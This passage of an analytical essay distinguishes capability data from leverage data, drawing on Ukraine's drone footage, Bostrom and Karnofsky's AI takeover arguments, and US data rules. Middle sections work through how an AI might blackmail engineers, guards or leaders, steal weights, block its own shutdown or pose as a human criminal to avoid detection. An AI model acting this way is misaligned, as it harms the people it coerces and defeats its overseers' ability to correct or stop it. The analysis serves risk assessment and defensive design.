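Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that Ukraine designed the arrangement to preserve its bargaining power. If it gave its partners copies of the footage, they would have less reason to cooperate. By keeping the footage, it can change the terms or withdraw permission, and partners have to return for new data as the war changes. This is close to what Vincent and colleagues call data leverage, except that a state exercises it. Britain may want to stay on good terms with Ukraine even though the footage contains no secrets about Britain.

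The no-download rule doesn't stop a model from keeping what it has learned. The blog post *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint* (guywj) points out that a supplier of training data therefore loses most of its bargaining power once training ends. The post favors arrangements in which the model has to query the owner's database for each task. Once a drone's model can recognize tanks, the drone's maker needs to return to Avengers Labs only if the model becomes out of date.

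Ukraine's bargaining power therefore depends on how fast its footage ages. The post claims that a model trained on footage from 2023 is "materially less useful" against the electronic warfare of 2025. CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* describes innovation at the front as taking months and sometimes only weeks, which also suggests rapid aging. Neither source measures the rate. A partner that leaves will have 6% of a model's value after two years if that value halves every six months, but 76% if it halves every five years.

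Pictures of targets may stay useful for longer than this argument implies. Electronic warfare mostly jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate, and neither changes what a tank looks like. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) describes how Ukraine reportedly gets around jamming. The pilot selects a target from outside the jammed area, and a computer vision model then follows the target's image and steers the drone the rest of the way. More jamming makes such models more valuable. The British ministry is particularly interested in drones that work without reliable communications or satellite navigation.

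Other things in the footage do change, as armies weld cages onto tanks, hide vehicles in new ways and introduce new drones. The ministry could measure the combined effect of these changes by training one model on frames from 2023 and another on the same number of recent frames, then testing both on this month's video. Valavi and colleagues ran a similar test on Reddit posts.

Ukraine also can't control all the footage of the war. DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence offers its own labeled collection for training AI. At 30 frames a second, half a million hours would contain about 54 billion frames, over 10,000 times as many as Avengers Labs has, although the labeling quality of the two collections may differ greatly. Livingstone says that Ukraine had already shared training data with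 allies before it opened the platform. Russia's drones film the war too, and UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ* reports that Russia also collects combat data for AI.

The United States and Israel have their own combat data, but Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that most of it comes from overhead surveillance and from fighting much weaker opponents, so it can't replace footage of two large armies using drones against each other. They acknowledge that synthetic data is improving and that partners may invest in alternatives if Ukraine restricts access too much. Ukraine also needs its partners' weapons, so it could hardly threaten to cut off their access to the footage.

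Ukraine's gains so far are modest or hard to attribute to the data. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* promises help from British universities, researchers and technology companies. Britain is already benefiting from a pilot project that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fiber-optic cables into sensors that protect a British defense site. Around the time of the signing, Britain also agreed to let the arms manufacturer MBDA release classified information about British parts of the SCALP missile so that Ukraine could assemble the missile locally. The announcement doesn't present this as given in exchange for the data, and Britain was a close ally long before the platform existed. According to Steckler and Winter-Levy, Ukraine's immediate goal is to sustain American military support, and an agreement with Britain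 doesn't show that footage can secure that support.

### How the cases compare

| | US personnel files | China's predicted data lead | Ukraine's drone footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Identified people and their families | Mostly consumers, so it transfers poorly to other tasks | Types of military target, useful to many drone makers |
| Exclusivity | The thieves and the US government have copies | Rivals can train general models on other data | Ukraine controls its platform, but others have similar footage |
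| Durability | Lifelong for fingerprints, shorter for debts and jobs | Varies with the type of record | Not measured |
| What the holder gained | The CIA reportedly withdrew officers, and former officials suspect that the files exposed others | No lead in general AI models by 2026 | Software licenses and British technical help, with no measured effect on the war |

Leverage data usually loses value quickly, and a single damaging message can be more useful than thousands of others. The personnel files are an exception in both respects, because fingerprints last for life and looking for diplomats who are missing from the files works only if the set is nearly complete.

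Ukraine's footage is unusual capability data. Unlike FineWeb, it is useful mainly for finding and hitting military targets, parts of it may become outdated within months, and Ukraine can refuse access to it. The last two features give Ukraine some bargaining power, but a lasting lead is harder to build because Ukraine has to keep replacing outdated footage. Once the war ends, new footage will stop coming, and partners that have already trained their models will have less reason to return.

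The holder's position also depends on whether others can find a substitute for the data. An American developer doesn't need Chinese payment records to build a good language model, and a drone maker that Ukraine turns away can try to get data from Enabled Intelligence. But a border guard checking whether a particular traveler once applied for an American security clearance has no substitute for that traveler's own fingerprint record.

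## How arguments about AI power use the two kinds of data

Arguments that AI could take over the world are mostly about what a very capable model could do, but the scenarios also include blackmail, which requires information about the victim. Laws against selling data to rival countries mostly address its use by spies, though US policy documents also warn that personal records could help other countries build better AI. Judging these arguments requires knowing which steps need a more capable model and which need information about a particular person.

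### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, an AI has a superpower only if it far exceeds the rest of civilization combined at that skill. Bostrom describes the skills and their uses but not the data they require, so the last column of this table is an inference.

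| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Does it need data about a particular target? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own design | No |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Some, about what opponents plan |
| Social manipulation | Recruiting helpers, persuading its guards to release it | Yes for a particular guard, no if any helper will do |
| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power | Not always, since the AI can look for flaws in common software |
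| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance systems | No |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence | No |

Bostrom also thinks one superpower can produce others. For example, an AI that excels at AI research could make itself better at manipulating people without first collecting files on anyone.

Bostrom retells a takeover scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which leverage plays a small part. The AI works out which strings of DNA produce useful proteins and emails them to laboratories that make DNA to order. It then finds someone it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive in the mail. The proteins form a primitive machine, which builds better machines until the AI has advanced nanotechnology.

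Blackmail is only one of three ways the AI could get someone to mix the vials, and almost anyone with an internet connection could do the mixing. If the first person refuses, the AI can offer money to someone else. But if it can't design the proteins, the plan fails no matter how much information it has about people.

Bostrom's main argument about capability data is that one improvement in a machine's reading would make a whole store of unused knowledge available to it at once. He calls such a store a content overhang. He imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads as fast as TextRunner, a research system that worked with 500 million web pages. Within a few weeks, the machine would have read the entire Library of Congress. It would then know much more than any human and think much faster, so Bostrom considers it at least weakly superintelligent.

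A participant in another session of the reading group, *Superintelligence 6*, asked why a machine that reads this well wouldn't already have read most of the internet while learning to read. Language models have developed in roughly this way, since training on web text uses up much of the overhang before they can read like a ten-year-old. Another participant suggested that a sudden jump might still happen if weaker systems couldn't read at all, but added that somebody would then have to explain the jump.

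Most of the data that models have not yet been trained on is private, such as emails, medical records and company files. An AI with access to all of it would learn some unpublished science and engineering, which could make it more capable, but it would also learn a great deal about the people and companies described in the files. Much of the remaining overhang is therefore data that gives leverage over people, which Bostrom's argument about libraries doesn't cover.

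The computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a different objection in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. He doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's advantage over people to a person's advantage over a mouse, and Davis asks whether the advantage might be more like an elephant's over a mouse.

One participant in that discussion argued that people 20,000 years ago were nearly as intelligent as people today but had few of our abilities, because they lacked writing and the knowledge accumulated since. If so, data that makes AI more capable matters even more than Bostrom's emphasis on intelligence suggests. But most of that knowledge is in libraries and on the web, where competing AI developers can read it too.

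In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asks what would happen if AI developers shared their algorithms. He expects that differences in performance would then come mainly from computing power and data. His argument is about data that makes AI more capable and that not every developer has. He seems less sure about data than about computing power, since he later writes of "computing power (and possibly data)".

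### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks whether AI systems could overthrow humanity if they cooperated to do so. He assumes they have roughly human skills, so his argument does not require superintelligence.

Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and could research how to run more copies on each chip.

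People could try to switch off the servers, so the AIs would need some property that nobody can shut down. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit people to rent it for them by manipulating, deceiving or blackmailing them, or by promising them good treatment once the AIs are in charge. They could also take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. If they already operated enough military drones, they could defend a piece of territory.

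Karnofsky's argument requires the AIs to be skilled and numerous, but it doesn't require blackmail, because they could still hire people, lie to them or hide on a company's servers. A single incompetent program with compromising photos of a landlord might blackmail him into providing a building rent-free, but it couldn't use the building to take over the world.

In an appendix, Karnofsky gives threats a larger role. AIs might threaten political leaders or the chief executives of companies that run many AI systems, and eventually gain control of substantial military forces this way. An AI would need damaging information about a particular president to blackmail them. It could threaten violence without such information, but it would need weapons or people willing to use them.

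### Capabilities that work only while secret

Pimpale separates public capabilities, which still work when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which opponents can neutralize once they find out. Nuclear weapons are a public capability because a state can make others back down by revealing them, without using them. A drone swarm that an AI company hides from its government is a covert one. Pimpale expects covert capabilities to cause more harm because their owner has to use them to benefit from them.

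Stolen passwords and undisclosed software flaws are covert, because a target who learns of them can reset the password or fix the flaw. Blackmail doesn't fit either category. To threaten the target, the blackmailer has to reveal that they know the secret, but they must keep it from everyone else because the target has nothing left to protect once it is public.

A very capable model is closer to a public capability, because it doesn't become less capable when rivals learn that it exists. They can still try to copy it or sabotage the data centers it runs on. Its training data can also stay valuable when people know about it. For example, it is widely known that Tesla has recordings from its customers' cars, and this doesn't make them less useful to Tesla.

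Pimpale lists eight pathways that might each be enough for a decisive advantage. One is social engineering, which usually means manipulating people into granting access or cooperation. Pimpale also proposes asking, for each pathway, how long someone would need to control a superintelligent AI to succeed. A rogue employee might have control for a few hours and the leaders of a military coup for a few days, so either could use a secret that would be useless in a year.

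### How a few secrets could decide a takeover

Leverage data could matter most when only a few people could stop someone from using an AI to seize power. At an AI company, a small group of engineers may be able to shut down a model, and another small group may have access to its weights. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, though officers would have to carry it out. The person seizing power might not need to persuade millions of people if they could keep a few from acting for three days.

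Leverage data hardly loses any value over three days. At the invented rates used earlier, the minister's secret has only about a 0.2% chance of becoming useless in that time. Other people who know the secret also have little time to expose it, and the target has little time to talk to a lawyer or check whether the threat is real.

A stolen password might be even more useful than a secret that could be used for blackmail, because it works without anyone's cooperation. An intruder who logs in as the administrator who controls a model's servers needs the password to work only long enough to copy the weights or lock out the other administrators.

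*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened a discussion of decisive strategic advantage. One reader offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example, because a few hundred men had twice defeated millions of people. Others replied that the Spaniards took the empires' leaders hostage, that European diseases killed many of their opponents, and that large numbers of local rebels joined the Spanish side.

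The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have local allies too. For example, it might advise one side in a world war and end up in charge afterward. The role of local allies makes the conquests a better comparison for Karnofsky's argument, in which AIs recruit human allies, than for an argument that depends mainly on control over leaders.

### Why the targets might not obey

Holding a leader hostage worked only briefly for Hernán Cortés, who led the conquest of the Aztecs. He seized their ruler, Moctezuma, in November 1519, but within eight months the Aztecs had chosen a new ruler and driven the Spaniards out of the capital. Cortés took the city in 1521 with a much larger army of local allies. A modern company can replace an executive in less than eight months, though three days may not be enough if nobody else knows about the blackmail.

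A target of blackmail can also confess or accept exposure, and most people would probably rather lose a job or a marriage than help someone take over the world. An engineer who knows that copying a model's weights could lead to a catastrophe, or to prison, has to weigh those risks against the harm of being exposed.

A blackmailer can try to hide the purpose of a demand, so that the victim is like the helper in Yudkowsky's scenario, who mixes the vials without understanding what they do. For example, an engineer might agree to postpone routine maintenance without knowing why the blackmailer wants the delay. But a bribe or a plausible lie might also persuade the engineer, so leverage data is easiest to use for the tasks where it is also easiest to replace.

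Each threat also gives its target a chance to report the AI. If an AI threatens five people and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it in time, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them does. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI hides its intentions until it no longer needs secrecy, and a single report could ruin this plan.

The AI could reduce that risk by posing as a human criminal, as one model posed as an employee in the blackmail experiments. Karnofsky also expects people to keep using AI after scattered incidents of bad behavior. A report might therefore get one model shut down without alerting the rest of the world to a larger plan.

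Institutions often require several people to approve important decisions. How much this helps depends on whether the blackmailer wants to make something happen or prevent it. Suppose three people each have an independent 20% chance of giving in:

| Company rule | What the blackmailer needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve copying the weights | All three give in | 0.8% |
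| All three must approve shutting down the model | At least one gives in and refuses approval | 49% |
| Any one of the three can shut down the model | All three give in and do nothing | 0.8% |

Joint approval makes it much harder to steal the weights but much easier to block a shutdown. A company worried about blackmail should therefore require several people to approve copying the weights, and let any one of several people stop the model. (The second of these rules has a cost, because an outsider could cause an unnecessary shutdown by blackmailing any one of them.)

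Leverage over a president, such as an embarrassing secret, might in theory defeat nuclear deterrence, which Pimpale says depends partly on leaders being willing to strike back. But a government that could already destroy its rival's missiles would have little use for the secret. Any other attacker would be risking its survival on the assumption that the president feared embarrassment more than the destruction of the country.

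The blackmail experiments measured only how often models make threats, and nobody has tested whether people would give in to them. Leverage data could plausibly decide a takeover that had already nearly succeeded, for example by delaying a shutdown for an hour. It is much less plausible that secrets alone could give someone lasting control over governments and armies.

### Executive Order 14117

US policy on selling data abroad addresses both kinds. In *Executive Order 14117*, President Biden (2024) told the Justice Department to restrict transactions that could give "countries of concern" access to Americans' sensitive personal data.

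Most of the order is about leverage. Biden warns that these countries could build profiles of federal employees and contractors for purposes "including blackmail and espionage". They could also collect information on activists, journalists and political figures to intimidate them. AI could help by finding patterns across unrelated datasets, which might identify people whose connection to the government isn't visible in any single dataset. Former US officials suspect that China exposed undercover CIA officers by combining stolen records in a similar way.

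Biden also warns that foreign governments could use bulk data to "fuel the creation and refinement of AI and other advanced technologies". This is a claim about capability data, but he connects it to leverage in the same sentence by adding that better AI would improve "their ability to exploit the underlying data". He describes a country obtaining Americans' records, using them to develop better AI, and then using that AI to learn more from the records. He doesn't claim that the records would put another country ahead in AI generally.

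The evidence is better for the last step in this chain than for the one before it. Language models can already identify some anonymous forum users and find secrets in old emails. But whether personal records help a country develop better AI depends on the type of AI. Records about millions of people could improve systems that recognize faces, predict disease from genes or match a person's records across databases. The earlier estimate for the US personnel files suggests that such records would do little for a general language model.

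A spy agency can also have an existing model read records it has bought or stolen, without training a model on them. Restricting sales of such records therefore protects people mainly by keeping them from anyone who might search them, and only secondarily by making foreign AI worse.

The order's definitions also fit the leverage concern better. Sensitive personal data must be "linked or linkable" to an identifiable American or to a distinct group of Americans, and the definition excludes public records and informational materials. The order therefore mostly doesn't cover the published web pages, textbooks and computer code that developers use to train general models.

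Biden also told officials to assess the risks from data that companies had already transferred. This makes the most sense for records that stay useful for a long time, such as genomes, because no later rule can make a foreign government delete its copy.

### The Justice Department's rule

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) puts the order into effect. The rule prohibits some transactions, including sales by data brokers, and restricts others. For example, US companies may enter certain supplier contracts only after meeting security requirements, as Covington's *Department of Justice Issues Final Rule* (2025) explains. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

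The main prohibitions took effect on April 8, 2025. Certain duties to check, audit and report transactions followed in October, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Finalizes Rule Implementing EO 14117* (2025), so the whole rule was in force by the start of 2026. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Restricting Flow of Bulk Sensitive Personal Data* (2025) lists penalties that include fines of up to $1 million or 20 years in prison for willful violations.

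The rule applies to "bulk" data, with a different threshold for each type:

- Genomes of more than 100 people.
- Fingerprints and other biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 people.
- Precise locations of more than 1,000 devices.
- Health or financial data on more than 10,000 people.
- Certain combinations of personal identifiers, such as Social Security numbers linked to device numbers, for more than 100,000 people.

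Most of these thresholds are far too low to be about training general models. At 5,000 tokens per health record, the same guess as for the personnel files, 10,000 records contain 50 million tokens, which is less than the executive's email archive. But 10,000 medical histories would give a blackmailer plenty of potential targets.

Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Targeting Bulk Sensitive Personal and U.S. Government-Related Data* explains that the rule covers bulk data even if it is anonymized, pseudonymized (with names replaced by codes), de-identified or encrypted. A blackmailer can't do much with nameless records, but Biden's stated reason for covering them is that foreign governments could put the names back by combining the records with other data. The provision also addresses the concern about AI capability, because developers can train on records without names, although Biden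 doesn't give that as a reason.

Other provisions fit one concern or the other more clearly:

| Provision | Concern it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Counts all transactions between the same parties over the preceding 12 months | Both, because splitting a large sale into small ones doesn't avoid the rule |
| Covers encrypted data | Mostly leverage, because a buyer who breaks the encryption later can still use old secrets |
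| Covers precise location data from listed government sites, whatever the amount | Leverage, because one phone's movements could reveal who works at a secret site |
| Excludes public records | Leverage, because a foreign government can already read them |
| Requires security measures for restricted transactions | Both, because they control who can read or copy the data |

In one of the rule's examples, a chatbot can reproduce health records from its training data. Licensing the chatbot to a buyer connected to a country of concern can count as a transfer of those records. The example concerns what the buyer could extract, not how capable the records made the chatbot.

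The rule does little to slow the spread of AI capability, because a Chinese developer can still download FineWeb or train on another model's answers. The rule also can't stop theft, which is how the hackers got the US personnel files.

### TikTok and DOGE

In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of the app. The government was concerned that China might obtain data on the app's 170 million American users and that it might secretly influence which videos they saw. The court based its decision on the concern about data.

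The court's reasoning was about leverage. TikTok could collect information about users and, if they allowed it, about the people in their phone contacts. The court accepted that China might use such data to track federal employees, build files for blackmail or spy on companies. It did not require proof that China had already done so.

ByteDance could also use TikTok's records to improve its AI. Knowing which videos millions of people watch to the end helps train a system that recommends videos, even without the viewers' names. But the court's decision didn't depend on that use, so it offers little support for the claim that Chinese access to Americans' data threatens the US lead in AI.

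A 2025 dispute over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) raised similar questions about the US government's own use of data. DOGE was a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. When its staff sought access to records at several federal agencies, labor unions and others sued, arguing that this violated privacy law. That June, the Supreme Court allowed DOGE staff to use Social Security records while one of these lawsuits continued. The records include people's earnings, bank details and medical information.

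Much of the lawsuit concerned who could read these records, which is a question about leverage. Critics also worried that xAI might train on government data. In May 2025, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said DOGE was using a customized version of xAI's chatbot Grok to analyze government data. Reuters could not establish which data DOGE staff had given the chatbot. The report suggested that staff may have given Grok federal records as context data, but it did not show that xAI had trained a model on them.

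Letting a model read data and training it on that data carry different risks and need different safeguards. If a model only reads a tax file, the main risk is that someone sees the answer or keeps a copy of the file. If xAI trained Grok on federal records, the records might improve Grok, and Grok might memorize some of them. Deleting the files afterward would not remove what Grok had learned.

Social Security records would probably add little to Grok's general abilities, because they consist largely of names, dates and amounts in a fixed format. Records of how officials resolve difficult benefit claims might be more useful, since a model could learn a particular kind of office work from them. These records could give xAI a lead in selling AI to the government, because its competitors wouldn't have them.

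Experts quoted by Reuters also worried that Musk might gain access to private information about federal contracts at agencies that do business with his companies. If he learned what a competitor was bidding, he could offer a slightly lower price. This would be leverage data, and it would be just as useful to him without Grok.

### Why the two claims get merged

People confuse the two kinds of data partly because both are called "data." Lee's comparison of data to oil encouraged readers to think of data as a single resource that a country can have more or less of. Barrels of oil of the same grade are almost interchangeable, but a million payment records can't replace one official's password or a good mathematics textbook.

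The same companies also hold both kinds of data, often in the same file. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to help word an email that hides a loss from investors, then corrects the chatbot's grammar. The request could give someone leverage over the manager, and the correction could help the company improve its model, so a thief who copies the conversation gets both kinds of data.

People confuse the two kinds of data partly because each can help produce the other. A capable model can find secrets in old files, and records about people can be used to train a model to predict what people will do. Someone who says that personal data "makes AI more powerful" may mean that it makes the model more capable, or that a model with the same capabilities can do more harm when it has access to the data.

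Treating the two claims as one can lead to opposite mistakes. Someone might conclude from the theft of the US personnel files that China had gained an advantage in building AI. Someone else might note that the files would do little to improve a model and conclude that the theft was harmless, although the CIA reportedly withdrew officers because of it.

### Four questions for any claim about data

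Four questions help separate the claims. Is the data still useful without names? Does it lose value when a rival has a copy? Will a model or person read it, or will a developer train on it? When does it go out of date? The table applies these questions to some of the claims discussed above.

| Claim | Works without names? | Worth less if a rival has a copy? | Read or trained on? | When does it expire? |
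|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spy could blackmail a contractor over a debt | No | Yes, because the rival might expose the debt | Read | When the contractor repays or reports it |
| An intruder could use a stolen password to delay a shutdown | No | Yes, if the rival's login alerts the company | Read | When the company resets it |
| A machine could gain abilities from every book in a library | Mostly | It stays useful but gives no lead | Trained on, in today's models | Slowly for history, faster for software |
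| Hospital records could improve an AI system for diagnosis | Mostly | It stays useful but gives a smaller lead | Usually trained on | Slowly, as treatments change |
| xAI could learn office work from federal records | Mostly | It stays useful but gives a smaller lead | Trained on | When the benefit rules change |
| Musk's companies could use a competitor's bid | No | Yes, if the rival also undercuts it | Read | When the agency awards the contract |

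The question about rivals is the easiest of the four to misread, because both kinds of data can lose value when others have them too. It helps to ask what the holder could still do if everyone had the data. The developer would still have a useful model, while the blackmailer might have no way to threaten anyone.

Leverage data is usually read rather than used for training, but this is also only a clue to which kind of data something is. A doctor's AI assistant can read a medical textbook as context data, but that doesn't make the textbook leverage data. A criminal could also use leverage data for training, such as by training a small model on one executive's emails to imitate that person's writing.

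The same record can sometimes serve both purposes, but for different reasons. A genome with no name attached can help train a model to predict disease, and the model stays useful even if other hospitals have the same genome. But anyone who matches the genome to a person can learn about that person's health risks, and the genome will remain accurate for life. A claim that "genetic data is strategically valuable" could be about either use. A rule that removes names and allows the data to circulate might work well if the concern is who can build better medical AI, but badly if the concern is who can identify a soldier.
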